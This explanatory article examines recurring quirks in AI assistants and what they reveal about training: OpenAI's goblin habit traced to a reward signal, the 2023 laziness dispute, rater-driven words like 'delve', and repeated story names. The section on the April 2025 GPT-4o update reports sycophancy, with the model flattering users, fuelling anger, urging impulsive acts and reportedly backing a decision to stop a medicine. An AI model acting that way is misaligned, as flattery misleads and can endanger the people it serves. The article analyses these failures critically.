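# Recurring quirks in deployed AI models and what they reveal about training

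## What counts as a quirk, and where one can enter a model

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other AI assistants run on large language models, which are programs that learn to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers then train the models further to answer questions and carry out tasks. They choose much of how an assistant writes, including its tone and the length of its answers, but assistants also have habits that nobody chose. OpenAI's models began to produce metaphors involving goblins, a lighthouse keeper named Elias appears in stories that don't call for one, and Google's Gemini has produced flat denials of the current year. Most such habits do little harm, but they are worth studying because they can enter a model by the same routes as a slight change in judgement, and a habit like mentioning goblins is far easier to count.

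### Four conditions

A quirk is a model behaviour that recurs across users and prompts, that the request does not call for, and that the developer did not intend. It must also have a fixed theme, so that an investigator can write down beforehand what to look for. A quirk at the level of a word, phrase or sentence pattern is a tic.

A quirk, unlike an ordinary error, recurs and has a fixed theme. An assistant that once gives the wrong year for a battle has made a mistake, and one that makes scattered mistakes about battles is weak at history, but neither has a quirk. A person usually has to read the exchange to judge whether the request called for the behaviour, because a search for a word like "goblin" also finds answers to questions about fantasy games.

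Whether a behavior was intended is the hard condition to judge, because outsiders mostly depend on the developer's word. Developers give assistants personalities on purpose, and OpenAI for a time offered ChatGPT users a "Nerdy" one whose instructions required playful language. OpenAI intended the playfulness, but the goblins were an accident, according to its *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Nobody could have told from the answers alone which of the two was intended.

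A quirk also differs from a loss of ability. As *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be* summarises, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do given the right prompt) from its behaviour (what it does with a given prompt). Pretraining, the first stage of training, mostly sets the capability, and later training shapes the behaviour. Their Normal Tech article *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* points out that a change in behaviour looks much like a loss of capability to a user whose usual prompt has stopped working. Many reports of a model "getting worse" may therefore describe changed behaviour.

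### The stages of training

Before training a model, developers choose a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens (words or parts of words). If the tokenizer's vocabulary includes a string that rarely appears in the training text, the model never learns what to do with that token. The resulting quirk depends on that exact string and should disappear when the user spells the string differently.

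During pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge collection of documents, so whatever is common in them, such as a stock plot or a popular name, becomes a likely continuation. To check whether a habit began at this stage, one would look for it in the pretrained model, before any assistant training.

Everything after that is post-training. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. People write some of these examples and other models write many. If the writers overuse a phrase, the model will learn it too. An investigator with access to the examples can search them for the phrase.

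Preference data consist of pairs of answers, each marked with the one a rater preferred. Training pushes the model towards the preferred answers, so a mild preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model. If a quirk entered this way, answers that show it would win clearly more than half of their comparisons in the data.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own answers. A reward signal, often computed by another model, scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This can strengthen a habit that was rare in all the earlier training data, and the habit should become more frequent during the run.

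Character training is post-training meant to give an assistant a stable personality and values. It uses the same methods as other post-training, so its quirks leave similar traces, but these quirks should look like exaggerations of an intended trait, such as warmth that turns into fussing.

Two entry points are outside training. The system prompt contains instructions that the model receives before the user's message, and a line in it can produce a habit in every conversation. Filters are separate programs that block or alter text on its way in or out, and their effects can look like the model's own behaviour.

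Three checks help to tell these sources apart.

| Entry point | In the pretrained model? | In rival companies' models? | With the system prompt removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Yes, with the exact string | Only with the same tokenizer | Stays |
| Pretraining | Yes | Often, since the collections overlap | Stays |
| SFT | Absent or rarer | Only with similar examples | Stays |
| Preference data | Absent or rarer | Possibly, if raters share a taste | Stays |
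| RL | Absent or rarer | Only with a similar reward | Usually stays, perhaps weaker |
| Character training | Absent or rarer | Unlikely | Stays |
| System prompt | No | No | Disappears |
| Filter | No | No | Stays until someone removes the filter |

Each of these checks has limits. Companies with closed models rarely release the pretrained version. Rival companies' models may share a habit because one was trained on the other's output. Leaving the system prompt empty doesn't guarantee that the model receives no added text. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) left the system prompt of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 empty and found that the model still had the current date, which OpenAI inserts on its own servers.

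The stages also affect one another. OpenAI reuses answers from reinforcement learning as examples for fine-tuning, so a word may appear in those examples because it was rewarded earlier. Some differences between models may also have no identifiable cause in the data. In a December 2023 statement quoted by the trade publication CIO Dive, OpenAI said that training runs on the same datasets can produce models that differ noticeably in personality and writing style. A habit may therefore disappear from the next model without the developer having found and fixed its cause.

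### Four grades of evidence

A user's screenshot is the weakest evidence for a quirk. If it is genuine, it shows that the model gave such an answer once, but not what the user had typed earlier or how many ordinary answers nobody posted.

Counts over many outputs are better evidence of a quirk than single examples. *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, from the makers of the coding tool Aider, reports how often the model wrote a placeholder such as "add logic here" instead of code on 89 programming tasks. GPT-4 Turbo did so on 12 of them with Aider's existing edit format. The tasks were chosen because they tend to provoke this fault, so 13% is not the rate in everyday use, but anyone can run the same tasks on the next model and compare the results.

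A controlled comparison goes further by changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) varied the date that many models receive in their system prompt. They made six open models always choose the most likely next token and kept every other setting fixed, so rerunning a model with the same date reproduced every answer exactly. Any difference under another date was therefore caused by the date. Such an experiment identifies what triggers a behaviour, but not which stage of training made the model sensitive to the trigger.

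The strongest of the four grades of evidence comes from tracing the habit in the developer's own training data. OpenAI did this for the goblins. Its staff compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words, and found one reward signal that tended to score the creature answers higher. The weakness is that only the developer can do the tracing, and outsiders cannot check it.

### Base rates and publicity

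Suppose a word used to appear in 1 of every 10,000 answers and now appears in 3. A headline could truthfully report a 200% increase, but the word is still rare. A user who reads twenty answers a day used to see it about once every 500 days and now sees it about once every 167.

The rise may also be due to chance. If someone checked only 10,000 answers before the change and 10,000 after, the finding rests on four occurrences, one before and three after. Four tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly five times in eight. With ten million answers on each side, the counts would be 1,000 and 3,000, which chance could not explain, but the word would be just as rare. A reported rise therefore needs both the rate before the change and the sample size. OpenAI writes that "goblin" rose by 175% in ChatGPT after the launch of GPT-5.1 but gives no absolute rate, so readers can't tell how often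 the word appeared.

The choice of test questions also matters. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and reported that accuracy at telling prime numbers from composites fell from 84% to 51%. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test had contained only primes. A model that can't recognise a prime would score 100% on such a test if it always answered "prime" and zero if it always answered "not prime". When they tried non-primes, they got far better performance. The model's default answer had changed, which made its arithmetic appear to have collapsed.

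Publicity makes quirks look more common than they are. People post strange answers rather than ordinary ones, and news outlets pick the strangest of those posts. If a service gives a hundred million answers a day, a habit that appears once in a million answers still appears a hundred times a day, and any of those answers could end up in a screenshot. Once readers have heard of the habit, they also start to notice it, so reports increase even though the model hasn't changed.

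### The winter-laziness claim of 2023

A dispute from December 2023 involved nearly all of these problems. Users had complained for weeks that ChatGPT was getting lazy, leaving code unfinished or explaining how to do a job instead of doing it. On 8 December OpenAI acknowledged the complaints in a post that Science Times (2023) reproduces. The company wrote that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional".

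Users then suggested that ChatGPT, which received the current date in hidden text, might have learned from people's writing to slow down in December, as people do. Matei Zaharia, who co-wrote the prime-number study, gave the idea some support. He told CIO Dive that the December text in the training data might have been less detailed than the May text.

Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal-data company UniCourt, tested it and described the results on 11 December (preserved in Willison, 2023). He gave GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task under two system prompts, one setting the month as May and the other as December, and collected 477 answers for each. The May answers averaged 4,298 characters and the December answers 4,086, a gap of 5%. A t-test, the standard check on whether two averages differ by more than chance, gave a p-value below 0.00000023.

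A day later Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, wrote that he could not reproduce the result with a sample of 240. He added that the lengths did not follow the bell curve that a t-test assumes. Van der Watt (2023), in *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, reports that a test better suited to such data found no difference either. Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, a second-hand summary, mentions another attempt with 80 answers per month, which gave a p-value of about 0.089, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

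Sample size explains part of the conflict. Lynch's figures imply that answer lengths had a standard deviation of roughly 630 characters, so a test on 80 answers per month would detect a true gap of 212 characters only a little more than half the time. Failing to find a gap at that sample size is therefore very weak evidence against one. Arawjo's failure to find one is stronger evidence, because 240 answers per month would give about a 95% chance of detection, or about 75% if 240 was his total, assuming he used a comparable task. His point about the bell curve is the weaker part of his case, because with 477 answers on each side, a t-test on averages tolerates considerable departures from that shape.

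A deeper problem with Lynch's design is that he compared December only with May. A difference between two dates doesn't establish a winter effect, and work from 2026 suggests that almost any two dates would produce some difference. Zahran and Khasawneh's team found that answer length changed by an average of 5% to 27% between two dates from 2024 to 2026, depending on the model and counting both increases and decreases. The month mattered for the two Llama models, while the year mattered for Mistral's and OpenAI's open models.

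Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave nine models the dates of 2024 and measured accuracy, not length. They found no trend over the year, with a median correlation of 0.02 between date and score. A winter slump could still produce a correlation near zero, since winter falls at both ends of the calendar year. The stronger evidence against a slump is that a given date moved two models' scores in the same direction only 51% of the time, as expected by chance. A slump common to all models should have raised that share. Rewording the system prompt in six ways changed one model's accuracy about as much as changing the date did. Neither team tested GPT-4 Turbo, so a December effect specific to that model remains possible.

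In any case, Arawjo judged the gap too small for users to notice, so it would not have explained the complaints, according to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*. The article favours a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI may have moved ChatGPT to GPT-4 Turbo, which it had announced on 6 November, about when the complaints began. This is also a guess, though it fits what came later. In January 2024 OpenAI released an updated GPT-4 Turbo "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'", according to its *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), but gave no cause for the problem. The next version, released in April, was much more prone to lazy coding than the November and January previews on the tests reported in Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024).

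## Goblins and other rewarded habits

The goblin case is unusually well documented because OpenAI traced the word through its own training data and published much of what it found. In November 2025, soon after the company launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began to look for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked for both words to be included. The check found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the level of use especially alarming at the time.

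### From a word count to a reward signal

GPT-5.4 came to ChatGPT on 5 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, and mentions of the creatures became even more frequent. Gizmodo reports that users complained of "goblin" appearing in "almost every conversation". OpenAI's staff ran a second analysis and this time found a pattern in ChatGPT's personality settings. The Nerdy setting's system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and included the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

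A playful prompt could explain some goblins, but it could not so easily explain why they kept getting more common from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected the training that teaches its models to follow personality instructions. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without the creatures. The reward signal that OpenAI had built to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

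OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but goblins also appeared in responses to people who had never chosen that setting. Staff therefore tracked how often goblins appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions.

They also searched the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5, the next model, and found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also increased. Frogs appeared too, but most of those mentions were appropriate in context.

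OpenAI concluded that it had built a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a distinctive word. The model then uses that word more often in its rollouts, the answers it produces during reinforcement learning. OpenAI reuses some of those rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A model trained on them becomes even more likely to use the word, so the next round of reinforcement learning starts from a higher rate.

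OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company added an instruction about goblins to the model's hidden prompt in Codex. Outsiders noticed the instruction before OpenAI explained it on 29 April. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School. He wrote on 28 April that such prompts are usually minimal, "so I assume it would otherwise mention goblins a lot".

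### What the clustering rules out

In the second analysis, Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which is 26.7 times the average rate. The other 97.5% of responses contained 33.3% of the mentions, or 0.34 times the average rate. Nerdy responses therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

OpenAI takes this as evidence that the habit did not come from a broad internet trend. If the model had picked it up in pretraining because people were writing about goblins more, the word should have spread more evenly across the settings. That argument is sound, and it works equally well against a tokenizer fault as the cause.

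The concentration alone doesn't establish what caused it. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also be more likely to ask about fantasy games, and a count of the word includes ordinary answers to those questions, but that probably can't fully explain a gap of 78 to 1. The Nerdy prompt is a stronger alternative explanation, because a model never rewarded for goblins might still mention them when told to be playful about a strange world. Giving the same prompt to a version of the model trained without the Nerdy reward would help separate the prompt's effect from the reward's, but OpenAI reports no such comparison.

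The audit of the reward signal avoids both problems because it compares answers to the same task. OpenAI doesn't publish how many datasets it checked, but there must have been at least 21, since 16 out of 21 is 76.2% and no smaller number of datasets gives a percentage that rounds to that figure. A fair coin lands heads at least 16 times in 21 tosses only about once in 75 attempts, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with only 21 datasets, if they are independent. Chance becomes somewhat more likely if OpenAI screened dozens of reward signals and picked out the most striking, but the clustering had already pointed to the Nerdy personality before the audit began.

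The audit can't show that the word itself raised the reward. Answers containing "goblin" are probably more playful throughout, so a reward designed to encourage playfulness would score them higher even if the word had no effect on the score. OpenAI could check this by replacing "goblin" with a neutral word in the same answers and scoring them again. The word would spread in much the same way in either case, because training raises the probability of everything in a high-scoring answer. But the distinction matters for the remedy, because if the reward was really for playfulness, deleting the goblins from the data and keeping a similar reward could let another creature take their place.

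### How a small advantage multiplies a rare word

OpenAI has not published how much higher the creature answers scored, but according to the standard theory of reinforcement learning for language models, even a modest advantage could have been enough to produce the habit.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained its early InstructGPT models. OpenAI fine-tuned them on example answers, then used reinforcement learning based on people's rankings of the model's outputs. In theory, the reinforcement learning step balances the reward for each answer against a penalty for moving away from the model as it was at the start of that step. The penalty is a constant, β, times a measure of distance, which is the average of ln(new probability ÷ old probability) over the answers the new model gives.

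Suppose that training finds the best possible trade-off for some prompt. Then there is nothing to gain by shifting a sliver of probability from one answer to another. That can hold only if the reward minus β × ln(new probability ÷ old probability) has the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives the result:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Here exp is the exponential function, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. The constant β sets how many points of reward are subtracted for a given distance from the starting model. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to its starting point, even when moving further away would increase the reward.

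Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when comparing two of them. If an answer with a goblin scores higher than the same answer without one, its odds relative to the other answer rise by a factor of exp(advantage ÷ β). An advantage equal to β multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For a rare word, odds and probability are nearly the same, so a word that used to appear in 1 out of 10,000 answers would now appear in about 2.7 out of 10,000. An advantage of 2β would multiply the word's frequency by 7.4, and an advantage of half β would multiply it by 1.6.

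A rise of 175% means multiplication by 2.75, which corresponds to an advantage of 1.01β. The 52% rise in gremlins corresponds to 0.42β. The first number is close to β by coincidence, and we can't infer anything about OpenAI's actual rewards from it, because the 175% covers all of ChatGPT, while the reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt.

The calculation changes if the reward applies only to Nerdy responses, where OpenAI used it. If these made up 2.5% of traffic in November too, and had earlier mentioned goblins no more often than other responses, their mentions would have to increase 71-fold to raise the total by 175% on their own. That requires an advantage of 4.3β. Nerdy responses would then contain about 65% of all goblin mentions. OpenAI's figure is 66.7%, though it seems to have measured this some months later.

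The best-known numbers in the case are consistent with goblins appearing only in the Nerdy setting. OpenAI believes the habit spread further and has other evidence for that, but the 175% figure alone doesn't show that it had spread to everyone.

### Did the goblins spread?

Two observations suggest that the habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality, also mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 did.

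The formula above can't produce either of them. It treats each prompt as a separate problem with its own rewards, so a reward under the Nerdy prompt changes nothing elsewhere. A real model uses the same weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) for every prompt, so an adjustment that makes the word "goblin" more likely in one context can make it more likely in others. If training raises the log-odds of a rare word by the same amount everywhere, the word's frequency rises by the same factor everywhere, which is roughly what OpenAI measured.

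If mentions rose by the same factor with and without the Nerdy prompt, for example by tripling in both conditions, the ratio between the two didn't change during the run. A 78-fold gap at the end would already have existed at the start, so it would have come from something other than that run, perhaps the playful wording of the prompt or earlier rounds of training. OpenAI doesn't discuss this possibility, and its text doesn't give the starting rates that would settle it.

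OpenAI writes that goblins and gremlins became less frequent in GPT-5.4 Thinking after mid-March because it had retired the Nerdy personality. If everyone who had used that setting began to get ordinary responses, the shares from the second analysis imply a fall in goblins of about 66%. Retiring a personality removes a prompt but doesn't change the model's weights, so the drop shows that the prompt brought out goblins but doesn't show what the reward had done. On 11 March, OpenAI also moved existing GPT-5.1 Thinking conversations to GPT-5.4 Thinking, which changed the mix of conversations just before the drop. GPT-5.5 is a better test of the reward's effect because its users never had the Nerdy prompt, so that prompt can't have caused its goblins.

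Even in that case, the habit could have spread in more than one way. It might have passed directly from one prompt to another during reinforcement learning, or through the fine-tuning examples, in which OpenAI found many creature words. The loop includes both routes. The second compounds, because each round starts from the rate at which the previous one ended. An advantage of β in every round would multiply a rare word's frequency by 2.7 after one round, 7.4 after two and 20 after three, even if the reward never increased.

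The toy model also assumes that training reaches its optimum, but in practice a model can only learn from answers it produces. If a word appears in 1 rollout out of 10,000, a batch of 20,000 rollouts will contain it twice on average, and about one batch in seven won't contain it at all. Luck in the early batches could therefore decide which of many playful words becomes common. This may be why the habit involved goblins rather than another creature, though OpenAI offers no explanation.

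A controlled experiment would answer most of these questions. Experimenters would train two copies of a model identically, except that one would receive a small reward for using an odd word under a single system prompt. They would count how often each copy used the word under many other prompts, before and after training. Any team with an open model and a modest budget could do this and learn how large the reward advantage must be to make the word more common, and how much of the increase carries over to other prompts. OpenAI's evidence for the transfer is that two factors rose together in closed models, and it has published no comparison run without the reward.

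### "Delve" and the preferences of raters

In the goblin case, other software most likely computed the reward. When the reward comes from people's judgements, a habit could start with the raters' taste in words. People have long offered this explanation for ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve", "intricate" and "realm", which soon showed up in scientific papers. Juzek and Ward (2025) tested it in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*.

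Juzek and Ward first asked at which stage of training the words come in. They compared two versions of Meta's small Llama 3.2 model, Base, which has had only pretraining, and Instruct, which has also had post-training. They gave both versions the first half of each of 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from 2020, before AI-written text was common, to continue. Each version produced over two million words. The verb "underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the Base text and 124.9 times in the Instruct text. "Firstly" went from 2.4 to 119.2, and "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51.4.

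Some of these ratios are less reliable than others. A rate of 0.6 per million amounts to one or two occurrences in the Base text, so one more "nuanced" there would have cut the word's 8,342% increase roughly in half. The list also includes "radar", which rose by 2,590% because a few of the abstracts were about radar and Instruct stayed on topic while Base did not. The overall pattern is more reliable. Instruct used 814 words significantly more than Base did, and it used 813 of them significantly more than the human authors did in the real second halves. The list also included 28 of the 32 words that earlier researchers had flagged as typical of AI.

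This places the habit in post-training but doesn't single out preference data, because Instruct had also been fine-tuned on example answers and trained for safety. Juzek and Ward argue that nobody has shown those other steps to cause overuse of words. That is a fair point, but it proves little because few people have looked.

The researchers ran an experiment with raters to try to close that gap. They had Llama Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords, then scored each word by how much more Instruct used it than Base did. For 30 of the abstracts, they paired a version full of high-scoring words with one that had few, both about 105 words long. They then asked 400 people which version of each pair they preferred. They recruited these raters from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South.

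Juzek and Ward excluded every version that contained any of the 21 best-known AI words, because the backlash against "delve" might have influenced people's answers. Their experiment on why models say "delve" therefore tested lesser-known AI words instead.

After the researchers excluded careless participants, 4,039 ratings remained, about half of the maximum. Raters chose the word-heavy version 52.4% of the time. A chi-square test puts the probability of a gap like that arising by chance at less than 1%, but it treats every rating as independent, although each person supplied up to 20. The paper also reports a regression that allows for differences between people and between abstracts. It gives the same 52.4%, with a z-value of 33.2, but that z-value measures the distance from zero rather than from the 50% expected by chance. It implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so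 the result is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%. Chance would produce a gap that large in either direction about one time in eight. The preference may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests.

The word "nuanced" is a further problem for this theory. It had the largest increase of all, so raters should have liked it. But when the word-heavy version contained "nuanced", raters chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the remaining pairs. Juzek and Ward spotted this pattern only afterwards, and suggest that readers had started to notice the word, as they have with "delve". That could be right, since people in 2025 had seen a great deal of AI text and the raters who shaped the first chatbots had not. If so, no experiment run today can fully recover what those early raters liked.

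The formula gives a rough estimate of how large an increase so slight a preference could produce. Developers usually convert preferences into rewards by assuming that the logarithm of the odds of winning a comparison equals the difference in reward. Odds of 52.4 to 47.6 then give a difference of 0.096. Meta trained Llama 3 with Direct Preference Optimization, which has the same optimum but uses no separate reward model. If β is 0.1, a plausible value, a difference of 0.096 raises the likelihood of the word-heavy version relative to the plain one by a factor of 2.6.

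"Underscore" became 29 times as frequent. At the same β, answers containing it would have to win about 58% of their comparisons to produce that increase. In the experiment, answers containing a whole group of such words won only 52.4%, and no single word can account for all of that preference. So if raters' preferences are the cause, something must have increased their effect: real raters who felt more strongly than the participants did, a smaller β, several successive rounds of training, or example answers that already contained the words. To find out which, Meta would have to search its preference data.

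Juzek and Ward leave open why raters would like these words. Nearly all of the words were already becoming more common before chatbots existed, and raters tend to be young, so the models may just have sped up that change. The pair's earlier work did not support some commentators' suggestion that the words are ordinary in the English of the countries where raters live. Alternatively, the job itself may create the preference, if people who skim unfamiliar text all day come to treat certain words as a sign of quality. In that case, raters anywhere would teach a model the same habit.

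### The update that flattered everyone

Users supplied the judgements directly in the GPT-4o episode of April 2025. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, and on 24 and 25 April OpenAI rolled out an update that made it markedly sycophantic. The model praised whatever people wrote. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive acts, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes a Reddit user's report that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday.

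*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first statement, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. The longer account, published on 2 May, explained that OpenAI trains its models on many weighted reward signals and that the update had added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

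A made-up example shows how that can happen even though every signal scores answers as before. In it, a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a plain one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on user feedback. If the primary signal has a weight of 80% and feedback 20%, flattery lowers the total score by 0.4 points. With weights of 60% and 40%, it raises the score by 0.2 points. At a β of 0.2, the first mixture divides the odds of the flattering answer over the plain one by about seven and the second multiplies them by 2.7, so a moderate shift in the weights changes the odds about twentyfold.

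The withdrawal of the update is good evidence that the update caused the flattery, but it is much less certain which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, writes that each of the changes "may have played a part", and reports no experiment in which it retrained the model without the thumbs signal. For the goblins, it at least published an audit of the reward.

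The update also did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched anyway. The trial users' approval should have carried little weight, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and the update had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings. Anything that users wrongly reward in training will tend to look like an improvement in a trial that relies on the same feedback.

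Later research supports the idea that people reward agreement. The French edition of Tom's Guide describes a Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, that tested 11 models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When asked about personal dilemmas, the models sided with the person asking 49% more often than humans did. The study's 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced that they had been right.

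Flattery counts as a quirk only if OpenAI did not intend it, and its intent is now at issue in court. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, sued the company on 14 October 2026. According to Tom's Guide, she accuses it of concealing features that make ChatGPT extremely agreeable, to keep people, including minors, on the platform for as long as possible. OpenAI has described the 2025 episode as a mistake, and its quick withdrawal of the update fits that description. A milder and more lasting tendency to agree is harder to classify, because a company that trains a model on user approval should expect that tendency.

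OpenAI has been adjusting the tone of its models ever since. On 3 March 2026 it updated GPT-5.3 Instant with changes that it said directly reflected user feedback. Thirteen days later it updated the model again to reduce teasers such as "You'll never believe…". The company didn't say what had caused them. Training may have rewarded continued conversation, which would favor lines that invite another message, but this is a guess. In August, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would offer a correction "when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful".

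The latest change, on 29 October 2026, applies to GPT-6 Luna, which began rolling out to Free and Go users three weeks earlier, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. OpenAI wanted shorter answers and less "excessively flattering language" (translated from the French wording in Tom's Guide). Paying subscribers get the new version only after they use up their quota for the main model.

In a supplement to its technical report on the model, OpenAI acknowledges that the new version makes more factual errors than the one from 7 October on all six of its measures, although still fewer than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. It shows those error rates only in a chart. For health questions it gives figures, which Infobae reproduces:

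| Test | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |
| Average answer length (characters) | 3,361 | 2,970 |

The MentalHealthBench score fell by about three points, and OpenAI gives a standard error of 0.97 for the new version. If the old version's standard error was similar, the drop is a little over twice its own standard error and probably not due to chance. Answers also became 12% shorter, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the lost accuracy comes from removing flattery or other content. It is unknown how much the flattery decreased. Infobae cites the AI news site Mixed, which pointed out that OpenAI's announcement contains no sample conversations or before-and-after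 measurement of flattery.

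## The same names, stories and numbers

Training can narrow a model's choice of whole answers as well as its choice of words. A model asked for a joke or a story may keep giving the same few answers, though countless others would be as good. Researchers call this mode collapse, after the statistical term for the most common value. *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023) describes an early measurement, in which researchers asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times and received 1,008 jokes. Apart from small differences in wording, 917 of them (91%) were the same 25 jokes.

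### Half the stories have a lighthouse

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, counted what models write when given no plot. They gave four models five versions of a request for a story, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each. The models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini and a small version of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3.

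Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. These were the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the word "lighthouse", and the occupations keeper, baker, mayor, clockmaker, fisherman, librarian and conductor. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%.

The 88.3% should be interpreted with care because Hamilton and Mimno picked the 11 words from these same stories for being so common there, and a few of them are ordinary words. "Mayor" appeared only about 7 times as often in the stories as in 2,700 English novels published between 2007 and 2021, and "baker" 8 times as often, but "lighthouse" appeared about 550 times as often and "Elias" 900 times.

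The paper's abstract describes little difference between the models, which is misleading about the names. This table gives uses per million words:

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | OLMo 3 | Published novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 2.7 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 3.9 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 0.0 |
| keeper | 4,185 | 1,777 | 899 | 714 | 7.2 |
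| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 5.5 |

Stories by Gemini, GPT, OLMo and Claude share a setting more than they share character names. Elias appears mainly in Gemini's stories, Mara in GPT's and Elara in OLMo's. Claude hardly used any of the three names, but 56% of its stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Amateur writers don't share these habits either. The name Elias appears in 50 of 272,600 human-written stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the Reddit writers answered many different prompts while the models repeatedly answered the same five. A better test would ask several thousand people to "write a story" with no further guidance. They would surely repeat one another too, but it is very unlikely that half of them would choose a lighthouse.

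Models still reuse names when given more detailed requests. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested 20 models on writing stories in English, Spanish, French and German that had to include five given objects in a set order. With no instruction about names, a model gave its most common name to about 21% of its named characters on average. Two characters picked at random from one model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time.

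The most common name was Elara in English, Elias in German, and Leo in both Spanish and French. Leo is also popular for real French babies, but only 0.7% of them were given the name, compared with 16.6% of the characters in French. On average, two languages shared only about nine of their top 50 names. Four of the models came in versions with and without a reasoning step before the answer, and the versions with reasoning did not produce more varied names.

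### Couples and trios

Models also tend to reuse certain names when they invent experts. For *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked nine versions of Claude, several GPT models and Gemini 2.5 Flash to make up scientists and other specialists. They used 30 prompts that called for one person and, for many of the models, another 30 that called for two.

Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, used the name Elena Vasquez in 66% of its answers about a single expert. When the prompt called for two people, 23% of its answers included both Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. Claude Opus 4 sometimes added a third character, named Amara Okafor or Amara Okonkwo. Gemini used Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers about a single expert, and often paired him with Lena Petrova. The GPT models used Elara Voss most often, but never in more than 23% of answers, and did not regularly pair her with another name.

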